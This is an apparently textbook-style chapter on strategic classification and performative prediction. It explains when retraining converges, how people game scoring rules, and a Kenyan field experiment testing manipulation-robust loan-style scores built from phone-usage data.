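In the earlier example of the hundred college applicants, those at 50 or above are qualified, and coaching can add up to 10 points to a score. Suppose the college starts with a mark of 50 and retrains every year. It finds out afterwards who was qualified, even among those it rejected, and chooses the mark that would have made the fewest errors on that year's scores. If several marks tie, it keeps the current one.

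As before, with a mark of 50, eleven people score exactly 50, and ten of them are unqualified. A mark of 51 would have rejected all eleven with only one error, so the college chooses 51. It does not choose 52, because that would also have rejected the qualified person at 51. The following year, though, new applicants aim for 51.

| Mark in force | Unqualified people at the mark (errors if kept) | Qualified people at the mark (errors if raised by one) | Next mark |
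|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 51 |
| 51 | 9 | 2 | 52 |
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 53 |
| 53 | 7 | 4 | 54 |
| 54 | 6 | 5 | 55 |
| 55 | 5 | 6 | 55 |

The college expects one error at a mark of 51 and gets nine, then expects two at 52 and gets eight. It stops at 55, because raising the mark again would reject six qualified people to keep out five unqualified ones. It keeps admitting those five every year, although a mark of 60 would produce no errors.

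The college cannot see this in its data. On the scores that a mark of 55 produces, a mark of 60 would appear to make ten errors, by rejecting the six qualified people at 55 and the four who scored 56 to 59. If the college used 60, it would make no errors, because those people would raise their scores. It could discover this by trying a mark of 56 for a year. It would count four errors instead of five, and could then keep raising the mark to 60.

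A mark of 60 is also stable, because the college makes no errors there and has no reason to change. Every mark from 55 to 60 is stable in this example, and retraining from 50 stops at the first one it reaches. Whether it stays there depends on how the college settles ties. When the mark is 55, nobody is left between 45 and 54, so any mark from 45 to 55 makes the same five errors on that year's scores. If the college always chose the lowest of these, it would drop to 45, return to 50 the next year and start climbing again.

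### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the population changes when the rule changes. If two rules are a distance d apart, the populations they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one population into the other.

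The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the loss is a steep bowl with a well-defined bottom, but if γ is zero, it may have a flat bottom or be a straight slope.

The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as either the rule or a person's data changes.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

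The proof compares the bank's retraining from two rules a distance d apart. The populations these rules produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given rule differs by at most εβd between them. Because the average loss has curvature at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most the change in slope divided by γ. The two retrained rules are therefore at most εβd/γ apart, which is less than d if ε < γ/β. In that case, each round multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges to the same rule wherever the bank starts.

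All of the conditions are necessary. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is always εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so γ = 0. If θ starts positive, y is positive too, and the best rule on that data is θ = −1. That rule makes y negative, so the best rule becomes θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens however small ε is, as long as it isn't zero. The rule θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

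A second theorem bounds how far a stable rule can be from an optimal one:

distance between them ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most that the loss on one person can change when that person's data changes by one unit. So if people respond only weakly to the rule, a bank that retrains until nothing changes ends up close to the best it could do. That is useful because the best rule can be hard to find directly. Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which all the conditions for convergence hold but the performative risk curves downwards, so the usual methods of gradual improvement may not find its minimum. Neither theorem covers the college, because it counts errors, and an error count changes in jumps and is not strongly convex.

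### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on the records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. The lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default.

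The simulated applicants wanted the lowest possible predicted risk, but they faced a penalty that grew with the square of any change to their features. Their best response was to shift the three features by −εθ, where θ is the list of weights on those features. The factor ε measures how easily applicants can change their features and is also the sensitivity in the theorem. The changes had no effect on whether anyone repaid.

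Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The lender's loss included a penalty on large weights that set γ to 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was that small. In another version, the lender took one small step towards a better rule each round instead of refitting completely. This also converged for small ε, although none of the values tested met the corresponding condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence, and in the worst case necessary, but a particular lender's retraining may still converge when ε is well above the limit.

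The simulation used real population data but modeled the applicants' responses. Every applicant shifted by the same amount in the same direction, even those whose risk was already very low, because the model has no cutoff beyond which looking safer stops being worthwhile. This makes the population change smoothly as the rule changes.

### When people respond too strongly

If ε exceeds γ/β, the bank could increase γ by penalizing large weights more heavily. But a strong enough penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, and the rule then converges because it hardly distinguishes between applicants.

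Another option is to keep using older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* shows that retraining on a combination of data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable rule in a broader class of problems. For example, suppose applicants overreact, so that retraining turns a weight of θ into −1.2θ. Starting from 1, the next weights are −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and they keep growing in size without limit. If the loss is squared error and the bank averages over its last two rounds of data, the sequence is instead 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11, and it shrinks toward zero.

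No such remedy works for every problem. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find a stable rule by any method, depending on the ratio ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining works if ρ is below 1, and other methods remain fast when ρ is very slightly above 1. When ρ is a little larger, the problem becomes PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Under mild conditions a stable rule also exists, even when ρ is large, but the bank may have no practical way to find it.

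How soon the problem becomes hard depends on how precise the answer must be. Finding a rule that is stable to within a small tolerance δ is hard once ρ reaches about 1 + 68δ, even if the loss is quadratic and the population shifts in proportion to the rule. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a method which learns about the population only by retraining can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

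These are worst cases, and the populations in the proofs can respond in ways that no group of loan applicants would. Nobody yet knows whether stable rules are hard to find in the basic game of Hardt and colleagues, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding them may be easier there. Hardt and colleagues had shown that finding the best rule in this game is hard in general, so an evaluator might settle for one that no change to the decision on a single feature profile would improve. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding even such a rule is as hard as a family of local search problems, known as PLS, for which nobody has a fast method.

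The theorem's strong convexity requirement also excludes most modern models, including neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore look for convergence under weaker conditions on the loss.

### When the population jumps

A lender that only accepts or rejects faces a more basic problem. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that when people respond perfectly to a cutoff, there is a spike of people exactly at it and nobody just below, like the college's eleven people at 55 and none from 45 to 54. If the lender then considers a slightly higher cutoff, it would reject the whole spike at once, and the number of errors would jump.

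The theorem's smoothness conditions then fail, even though the population's sensitivity may still be low. Raising the cutoff slightly may move the spike only slightly, so the earth mover's distance can stay small. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example in which the population is insensitive in this sense and no stable rule exists.

They also doubt that real populations look like this. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for their best interest rates, on a scale from 300 to 850. If borrowers had responded perfectly, the distribution of scores would have had a spike at 620 and a gap below it, but it was continuous. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, and some restaurants post fake reviews. Yet the number of restaurants does not jump significantly at the points where ratings round up.

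Scores on New York's high school exit exams did spike just above the pass marks. Teachers caused the spikes, because they knew the pass marks and could adjust a grade by exactly as much as a student needed. The spikes disappeared after a 2012 grading reform, although students had as much reason as before to pass. The exams are the most informative of these cases because they show both what perfect responses look like and what it takes to produce them. The FICO evidence is weaker, since lenders also considered other things and did not all use the same cutoff. Where the distribution is smooth, people may still have responded, but less precisely.

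Conclusions about retraining depend on whether everyone is assumed to respond perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a stable cutoff on a single score exists in that case, but not if any fraction of people, however small, never respond. When everyone responds perfectly, the range just below the cutoff is empty. If a few people who never respond remain there, the evaluator can see that it is rejecting qualified applicants and that lowering the cutoff would admit only them, so it has a reason to lower it.

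In the college example, suppose there are ten applicants at each score and one of each ten ignores the mark. Retraining from 50 raises the mark to 55 as before. At 55, the college admits 45 unqualified people who raised their scores to the mark, and rejects five qualified people, at 50 to 54, who did not respond. On this year's scores, keeping the mark would make 50 errors, raising it would make 60, and lowering it to 50 would make only 45. The college returns to 50, the applicants who respond to the mark adjust, and the cycle starts again. In simulations with 100,000 people, Jagadeesan and colleagues found large swings like this even when the share who never respond was close to zero.

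### Imperfect responses

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model, each person responds as if the rule were θ + η, where η is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the pass mark is 55. An applicant who starts at 46 and believes the mark is 53 will raise their score by seven points and fail. One who believes it is 56 will raise it by ten and pass, and one who believes it is 57 will give up. Such errors can occur even when the rule is public. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which people's responses varied widely even when they could see the exact weights in the rule.

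The model randomizes the threshold each person aims for, so nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth, as some people would if the model added noise to their final scores. Because people aim at different thresholds, some stop short of the real one and others overshoot it, so scores neither pile up at the real threshold nor leave a gap just below it.

With noise, the population changes gradually with the rule. If two cutoffs are d apart, the resulting populations differ in at most a d/(2σ) share of people. This gradual change guarantees that a locally stable rule exists, meaning one that no small adjustment would appear to improve, even when some people never respond. If the lender's loss is smooth and strongly convex, and there is enough noise to bring the sensitivity below γ/β, the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies again. In the simulations, noise also greatly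 reduced the swings from retraining.

Noise also affects the optimal cutoff. An evaluator who expects perfect responses sets a high cutoff, like the college's mark of 60. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved, for a single score, that this cutoff is at least as high as the optimal one for any population whose members never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and never lose out when the cutoff falls. Assuming perfect responses therefore also leads to the highest social burden, which is the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted.

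Suppose six of the ten applicants at each score ignore the mark. A mark of 60 admits nobody unqualified but rejects 60 qualified people who did not respond. A mark of 50 admits 40 unqualified people and rejects nobody qualified. A college that assumes everyone responds perfectly would choose 60, which would produce more errors and also burden the qualified people who do respond.

An evaluator can estimate σ by asking people what they think the rule is, without trying out rules on them. But the model doesn't explain where the errors come from, and it assumes they average out to zero. If most applicants believed a rumour that the mark was 60, their errors would point the same way, and σ alone would not describe them.

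### Who moves first

All of this assumes that people finish responding before the evaluator changes the rule. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to adapt to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, adapting to the current filter is pointless, because it will have changed before most of the messages arrive. The spammers now move first, and have to choose messages that will still do well after the filter has reacted.

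Something like this has happened on ride-sharing platforms, where fares rise automatically when few drivers are available. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study in which drivers coordinated to log off, waited for fares to surge, and then logged back on.

They call an evaluator proactive if it updates more slowly than its subjects and reactive if it updates faster. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a proactive evaluator can reach the rule that is best for it when it leads, and that play with a reactive evaluator approaches the outcome that is best for subjects when they lead. Instead of retraining in the usual way, the proactive evaluator tries slightly different rules, waits for people to respond to each, and moves towards those that turn out better, as the college could have done by trying 56.

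It may seem that the evaluator should always want to lead, but in one example both sides do better when the subjects do. Suppose an evaluator predicts an outcome as θx from a single feature x, and the true weight is 1. Everyone can increase x by the same amount m, up to a limit of 3, without changing the outcome. If x originally has mean 0 and variance 1, the evaluator's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is

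½[(1 − θ)² + (mθ)²]

For a given m, the best weight is θ = 1/(1 + m²). If the evaluator leads, subjects shift by the full 3 for any positive weight, so the evaluator chooses θ = 0.1. Its loss is 0.45, and subjects raise their predictions by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If subjects lead, they know that the evaluator will put less weight on the feature if they shift it more. Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. The evaluator then chooses θ = 0.5, and its loss falls to 0.25. Subjects gain 0.5 while changing their feature by only a third as much.

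This result depends on two features of the model. First, the prediction formula has no constant term. If it had one, the evaluator could subtract any shift that is the same for everyone. Second, the subjects act together. A single applicant among thousands has no noticeable effect on the next rule, so they would gain by shifting the full 3 while everyone else held back. Drivers who agree to log off together can lead in this sense, but it is harder to see how separate loan applicants could.

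Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression in which only people with the unfavourable label can change their features. Neither side does worse when the subjects lead, and in simulations both often did better. The advantage disappeared when people could change little or when most already had the favourable label. In the analysis, only the evaluator can choose its speed. If both sides could choose and both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and they might never interact.

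### Several lenders at once

Applicants usually face more than one bank, and banks watch each other. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026) simulated a population of lenders and a population of applicants. Both lenders and applicants tend to copy others of their own kind who are doing better. Lenders choose a medium or a high cutoff. Applicants who can repay either leave their applications as they are or pay to strengthen them. Those who cannot repay either fake a better application cheaply or pay more to become able to repay.

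A medium cutoff accepts everyone, including bad applicants who fake, while a high cutoff accepts only good applicants who have paid to strengthen their applications. A lender gains 15 from a loan that is repaid and loses 50 on one that isn't. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, the simulated market almost always ended up with high cutoffs. Good applicants paid to meet them, and bad applicants faked but were still rejected. The lenders made no errors, but every good applicant paid for improvements that a medium cutoff would not have required.

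With 100 lenders and 200 applicants, the market settled on a much better outcome if lenders could detect fakes at the medium cutoff. Lenders kept that cutoff, good applicants needed no extra effort, and bad ones improved. With 10 lenders and 290 applicants, the market was in the harsh outcome about 14% of the time, even though lenders could still detect every fake. When there are few lenders, one lender's chance switch to a high cutoff can more easily spread to all the others. Applicants then adapt to high cutoffs, so the lenders have no reason to go back.

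Having fewer lenders does not always make things worse, because fewer of them experiment and harmful switches start less often. With 80% good applicants and cutoffs that fakes could pass, the harsh outcome was most common at around 30 lenders out of 300 players, and less common with more or fewer. The simulation is not evidence about monopoly power, because its lenders do not compete for customers or set prices, and their number matters only through chance and imitation. The exact figures depend on how often players copy mistakes and on the assumption that each side has just two options.

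## A phone app in Kenya: scores from a regression, tested on real people

Many evaluators give people a score instead of accepting or rejecting them. A lender may offer larger loans to people it predicts will repay, and an aid programme may pay more to people it predicts are poor. In Kenya, lenders use phone apps to set loan sizes based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a way of making such scores robust to gaming. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this sort. Borrowers have good reason to learn which habits raise their limit. One fraudster spent months generating data with 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

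Björkegren and colleagues adapted ordinary regression to account for people changing their behavior in response to it. They then tested the method on people in Kenya, paying participants according to their scores. As far as the researchers know, this was the first field test of a strategy-robust rule.

### How far people move for a higher score

The label y is now a number, such as a person's income. The evaluator predicts it with a linear score, α + βx, where x is a feature, β is the weight on it and α is a constant. The evaluator's loss is the squared difference between the score and the label. The subject wants to maximize the score minus the cost of changing x.

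Björkegren and colleagues assume that this cost is quadratic. Moving from x to x' costs ½c(x' − x)², so every further unit of change costs more than the one before. The first few extra text messages can go to friends, but it takes some effort to find a use for the hundredth. The next unit always adds β to the score, while its cost, c(x' − x), keeps growing. The subject stops where the two are equal:

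x* = x + β/c

With a weight of 3 and c = 1, everyone raises the feature by 3. That adds 9 to their score and costs them 4.5.

With several features, x and β become lists of numbers, the costs form a table, or matrix, C, and the formula becomes x* = x + C⁻¹β. Each diagonal entry of C is the cost of changing one feature, and the other entries describe how changing one feature makes it easier or harder to change another. If these other entries are all zero, each feature moves by its own weight divided by its own cost, and the score rises by the sum of β²/c over the features.

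In the yes-or-no game, only people just short of the boundary respond. Here there is no boundary, so everyone responds, including those with the highest scores, and how much they change doesn't depend on where they started. Applicants to Perdomo and colleagues' simulated lender responded the same way.

Ordinary least squares chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·x)²

on the old data. The strategy-robust version puts the changed features in place of the original ones:

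(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

The weights now appear twice because they determine both how the evaluator interprets the features and how much people change them. If the evaluator raises a feature's weight to use more of its information, people also have more reason to change that feature.

### Equal shifts and unequal ones

If everyone has the same costs, the evaluator can fully correct the predictions for gaming. With a weight of 3 and c = 1, all scores rise by 9, so the evaluator subtracts 9 from the constant and every prediction is as good as before. (This is why the example of Zrnic and colleagues in the previous section needed a formula with no constant.) Each person still bears a cost of 4.5 for changes that gain them nothing, because anyone who alone made no changes would get a score 9 too low.

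The trouble comes from differences between people. Suppose one person can change features γ times as easily as somebody with cost c, so that their cost is c/γ. Their score then rises by γβ²/c. The evaluator can subtract the average rise but cannot tell who gained more than the average and who gained less. If γ is unrelated to the features and the label, this adds

Var(γ) · (β²/c)²

to the average squared error. The weight enters to the fourth power, so halving it reduces this error by a factor of 16.

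Suppose x has a variance of 1 and the label is 3x plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Let c = 1, and let γ be 1 for a random half of the population and 10 for the rest. In the table below, the evaluator has already adjusted the constant to remove the average rise.

| Weight on x | Rise in score, harder and easier movers | Error from unequal gaming | Error from using too little of x | Total, with noise |
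|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 and 90 | 1,640 | 0 | 1,640 |
| 1 | 1 and 10 | 20.3 | 4 | 24.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 and 1.6 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.3 |

The best weight is about 0.4. The true relationship has a weight of 3, but an evaluator who uses that weight does far worse than one who ignores the feature and gives everybody the same score.

Analysts often shrink weights for a different reason, to keep a formula from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. LASSO, a common method, adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which reduces the weights of weak predictors to zero. But it selects predictors by how well they work in the old data, where nobody was gaming. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the better of two predictors was also eight times easier to change. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the other predictor first and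 kept the one that people would game. The robust method shifted weight away from the gameable predictor as gaming became easier.

### A formula that fails once people respond

A second simulation used three features and 10,000 people. The label was roughly three times the first feature, with weights of only 0.1 on the other two. The costs of changing the three features were 1, 2 and 4, and a random half of the people could change all of them ten times as easily as the other half. The evaluator knew these proportions but not which half each person was in.

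| Rule | Weights on the three features | Loss on the data used to fit it | Loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Least squares, refitted once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Least squares, refitted twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Least squares fits the old data almost perfectly. Once people respond, the weight of 3 inflates scores by about 9 for half of the population and about 90 for the other half. The squared errors, 81 and 8,100, average about 4,090, which is nearly all of the loss.

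The robust rule cuts the weight on the first feature to a tenth and puts more on the second. The second feature adds little to predictions in the old data, but it can substitute for the first because the two have a correlation of about 0.7, and it is twice as hard to change. Scores now rise by about 0.2 in one half and 2.1 in the other, and the constant term offsets the average rise. The rule still predicts poorly. Its loss is 6.86, only about a third lower than the loss of about 10 from giving everyone the same score.

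Refitting least squares after each round doesn't solve the problem. After the first round, the first feature mostly reflects how easily people can change it, so the regression drops it and puts the weight on the other two, which people had hardly changed. People then change those two and leave the first alone, which makes the first a good predictor again, and the next refit puts weight back on it. After a thousand rounds the rule was still alternating, with losses of about 8,400 and 1,100. In each round the evaluator would see a small error on the data it had just fitted the rule to.

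Keeping all the old data reduces this instability, as averaging over past rounds did for the lender. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) refit least squares each round on all the data collected so far. The loss was 10.1 in the third round and eventually settled at 7.19, close to the robust rule's 6.86. So in this example, planning ahead helps mostly by avoiding the losses of 4,198 and 1,491 in the first two rounds. An evaluator that can tolerate a bad start, or can begin with a small group, has less need to plan ahead.

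The robust rule also isn't stable under retraining. If an evaluator adopts it and later fits an ordinary regression to the data it produces, the regression may give different weights, because it doesn't account for how people would change their behavior in response to them. A lender using a robust rule would have to forgo this routine update.

Unequal ability to game a rule doesn't always increase its loss. In Spence's model, schooling is informative because it is easier for more productive workers, and gaming can be informative for the same reason. In one simulation in the appendix, people with higher labels find it easier to change the main feature, and gaming reduces the loss of the least-squares rule from 24.6 to 20.5. The robust rule reduces it further, to 10.4, mostly by lowering the constant. When people with higher labels find it harder to change the feature, gaming raises the least-squares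 loss to 80. The robust rule reduces the weight on that feature from about 2 to 0.3 and has a loss of 29.

### Paying people to change their habits

An evaluator has to know C to use the robust method, and old data don't contain it. Björkegren and colleagues measured it with an experiment. They and the Busara Center, a behavioural research organisation in Nairobi, enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded over 1,000 facts about how they used the phone, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, the apps they opened and the battery level.

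Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a randomly chosen "challenge" for the following week. In control weeks participants received a flat payment, which gave them no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers randomised both the behaviour and the rate. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money by doing more. Because the offers were random, the difference in behaviour between them measures the response to the money.

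The response per cent of payment gives the cost, since the model predicts a change of β/c:

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Implied change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

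The order is plausible, since texts are cheaper than calls and making a call is easier than getting somebody else to make one. Some behaviours, such as the average length of a call, barely responded. But some of the estimates are rough. In a simpler regression, the estimated response of texts sent was 24.5 for each US cent of payment, with a standard error of 16.1.

The experiment also tested the assumption that costs are quadratic, which implies that doubling the payment should double the response. This was approximately true, although people seemed to respond less to the threat of losing money than to the chance of earning it. The researchers couldn't measure most of the effects that paying for one behaviour had on others. Paying for missed incoming calls did make people send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them, but about 95% of such cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable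 from zero. The researchers therefore set all the cross-effects to zero when they computed the rules.

Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour. Observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, compared with ten times as easy in the simulation.

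### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app paid people according to what a formula predicted about them. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Using a phone the way high earners do doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change people made to their phone use in response to the challenge was gaming.

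The researchers had fitted a standard LASSO rule and a robust rule for each target, with at most three features in each. For income, in US cents:

- The standard rule paid 301, plus 0.625 for every call made, minus 0.395 for every text sent, plus 0.065 for every text received.
- The robust rule paid 305, plus 0.542 for every call made, minus 0.107 for every text sent, minus 0.121 for every evening text.

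The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three-quarters.

Chance decided which rule a participant faced and whether they could see it. With a hidden rule, they learned only the target and the maximum reward. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to find out what different behaviour would earn. The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between the payment the formula assigned and the payment that the person's true characteristic called for. These are the errors in dollars, with standard errors in brackets as the 2026 appendix gives them:

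| Target | Standard, hidden | Standard, disclosed | Robust, hidden | Robust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.549 (0.238) | 3.675 (0.219) | 3.525 (0.252) | 3.484 (0.218) |
| All eight targets pooled | 3.780 (0.089) | 4.641 (0.155) | 3.710 (0.061) | 4.130 (0.096) |

Across all targets, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Both increases are relative to the hidden standard rule, because most lenders now use it. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. In a 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren and colleagues had put the robust rule's loss at about 8%.

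When all the targets are pooled, the difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495), because the two figures are based on only 90 and 74 weekly observations. The pooled result also held when the researchers excluded everyone they had earlier paid for a behaviour that the rule used, with errors of $4.68 for the standard rule and $4.11 for the robust one.

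However, Björkegren and colleagues picked the targets partly because the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare, which favours targets sensitive to gaming. Besides income, the targets included intelligence, marital status, technical skill, and several measures of how much people used their phones and how many friends they had. For intelligence, their model had predicted that gaming would raise the error only from $4.97 to $4.99, even under the standard rule. A lender choosing a target for its own reasons might gain much less than 23% or 9.3%.

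The ten phone behaviours also predicted income poorly, together explaining under 3% of its variation. Before anyone gamed the formula, paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1% larger than that of a formula using all ten. Real lenders have more applicants and longer records, so they can predict more accurately, but they also have more to lose when a good predictor stops working.

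The setting differs from lending in other ways. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so participants could earn a few dollars but never had to repay anything. The app openly invited them to act like someone else, which a borrower might regard as dishonest. The last stage covered only eight weeks, and the researchers had to discard one of them after a server failure. They later found errors in their calculations, but these had little effect on the rules. Under the corrected model, the median robust rule in the experiment still achieved an estimated 90% of the available improvement.

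### Where the model was right and wrong

When participants could see the formula, they responded roughly as the theory predicts. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5% when people knew only the target. Someone told to act like a high earner might not guess that rich people in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts.

The sizes of the changes are much less certain. For the disclosed standard income rule, the estimated costs imply that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call. Participants who saw a disclosed income rule sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls, but the standard errors were 11.0 and 12.9, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. The implied gain from gaming this rule is also only about 5 cents, so probably not everyone worked it out.

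The model overestimated how badly the standard rules would fail when disclosed. It predicted a pooled error of about $7.80, but the observed error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted about $4.02, close to the observed $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that would encourage a lot of gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

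The researchers also tested how well versions of the model could rank the disclosed rules by accuracy. Without the unexplained differences in ability between people, the model ranked them no better than a version in which nobody changes their behavior. With those differences, it did almost as well as the ordinary method does for hidden rules. This supports the earlier argument about equal and unequal shifts, since a shift common to everyone is mostly absorbed by the constant. However, the researchers had to choose how much ability varied. They initially set the variation high enough to make the robust rules noticeably different from the standard ones, and setting it too high made the rankings worse again.

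### Cheaper ways to protect a score

Paying hundreds of people to change their habits is a slow way to build a formula. The researchers used their estimates of how hard habits are to change to simulate some alternatives for income and intelligence. None of the simulated results come from people actually facing the rules.

An evaluator could simply drop the features that are easiest to change. For income, LASSO restricted to the half of behaviours that were hardest to change had a predicted error of $3.60 when the rule was disclosed, against $3.88 without the restriction and $3.59 for the robust rule. This crude method achieved almost all of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than unrestricted LASSO, because the features it excluded were useful even after some gaming. The evaluator would still need some idea of which behaviours are hard to change, and a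 guess can be wrong. Average battery level was one of the best predictors, and people could easily change it by keeping the phone plugged in.

Another option is to ask people for their guesses. The researchers surveyed 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, about how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents thought a call would cost about 1.4 times as much to change as a text, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. Yet a robust rule built on these guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 for income, which is most of the improvement from $3.88 to $3.59. The guesses made no real difference for intelligence.

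Retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than the original.

A lender that already uses a formula can't observe how its applicants would behave without one. It can still estimate their costs of changing behavior by varying the weights at random and comparing the responses, though the result depends more heavily on the model being right. It also doesn't need to observe each applicant repeatedly. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen paid week per person and averaged the estimates over many draws, they got nearly the same costs as before.

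### When people misread the weights

The Kenyan participants had at most three features to consider and could use a calculator. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) studied what happens when people can see a rule's weights but misjudge how much each one matters. They returned to yes-or-no decisions and combined a model with a user study.

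Suppose a college accepts anyone whose weighted score is at least 60, with a weight of 0.8 on an exam and 0.2 on an essay. Applicants think the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The effort needed to change the two marks is the sum of the squared changes, and every applicant can make the changes they think are necessary.

| | Applicant strong on the exam | Applicant strong on the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and essay marks at the start | 60 and 30 | 40 and 80 |
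| True score at the start | 54 | 48 |
| Score the applicant believes they have | 48 | 56 |
| Marks after responding | 73.8 and 39.2 | 44.6 and 83.1 |
| True score after responding | 66.9 | 52.3 |

Both believe they have reached exactly 60. The first applicant has wasted effort by doing more than necessary. The second has done too little and is rejected, but would have scored 60 with a correct reading of the weights. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, other people make no effort because they wrongly think the boundary is out of reach or that they are already past it.

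Such mistakes make people worse at gaming, which helps the evaluator when the applicant who falls short is unqualified. But if the college raised its standard because it expected applicants to respond, as with the pass mark of 60 for the hundred applicants, qualified people also have to respond correctly to get in. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an evaluator can do worse with biased applicants than with perfectly rational ones when many of the people who fall short are qualified and many of those who overshoot are unqualified.

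In the user study, participants tended to underestimate how much the most important feature mattered and overestimate how much the least important one did. The bias was stronger when the rule had more features or when the weights were more unequal. Some participants also put disproportionate effort into whichever feature started lower, even when the weights were similar. Misjudging the weights would not by itself explain this behavior.

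These errors go in the same direction, so they don't average out across people, unlike the random errors in Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model. They would also affect a regression score. If everyone reads a weight of 3 as 2, they raise a feature with a cost of 1 by 2 units instead of 3, and their scores rise by 6 instead of 9. An evaluator that subtracted 9 from the constant would make everyone's score 3 too low.

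## A course grade: which kind of effort a rule rewards

The changes people made to their phone habits in Kenya were all gaming, so the researchers could only try to limit the harm. By contrast, when a teacher announces how the course grade will depend on homework and a test, students can raise their grades by studying. But they can also cheat on the test or copy their homework, and the teacher sees only the marks.

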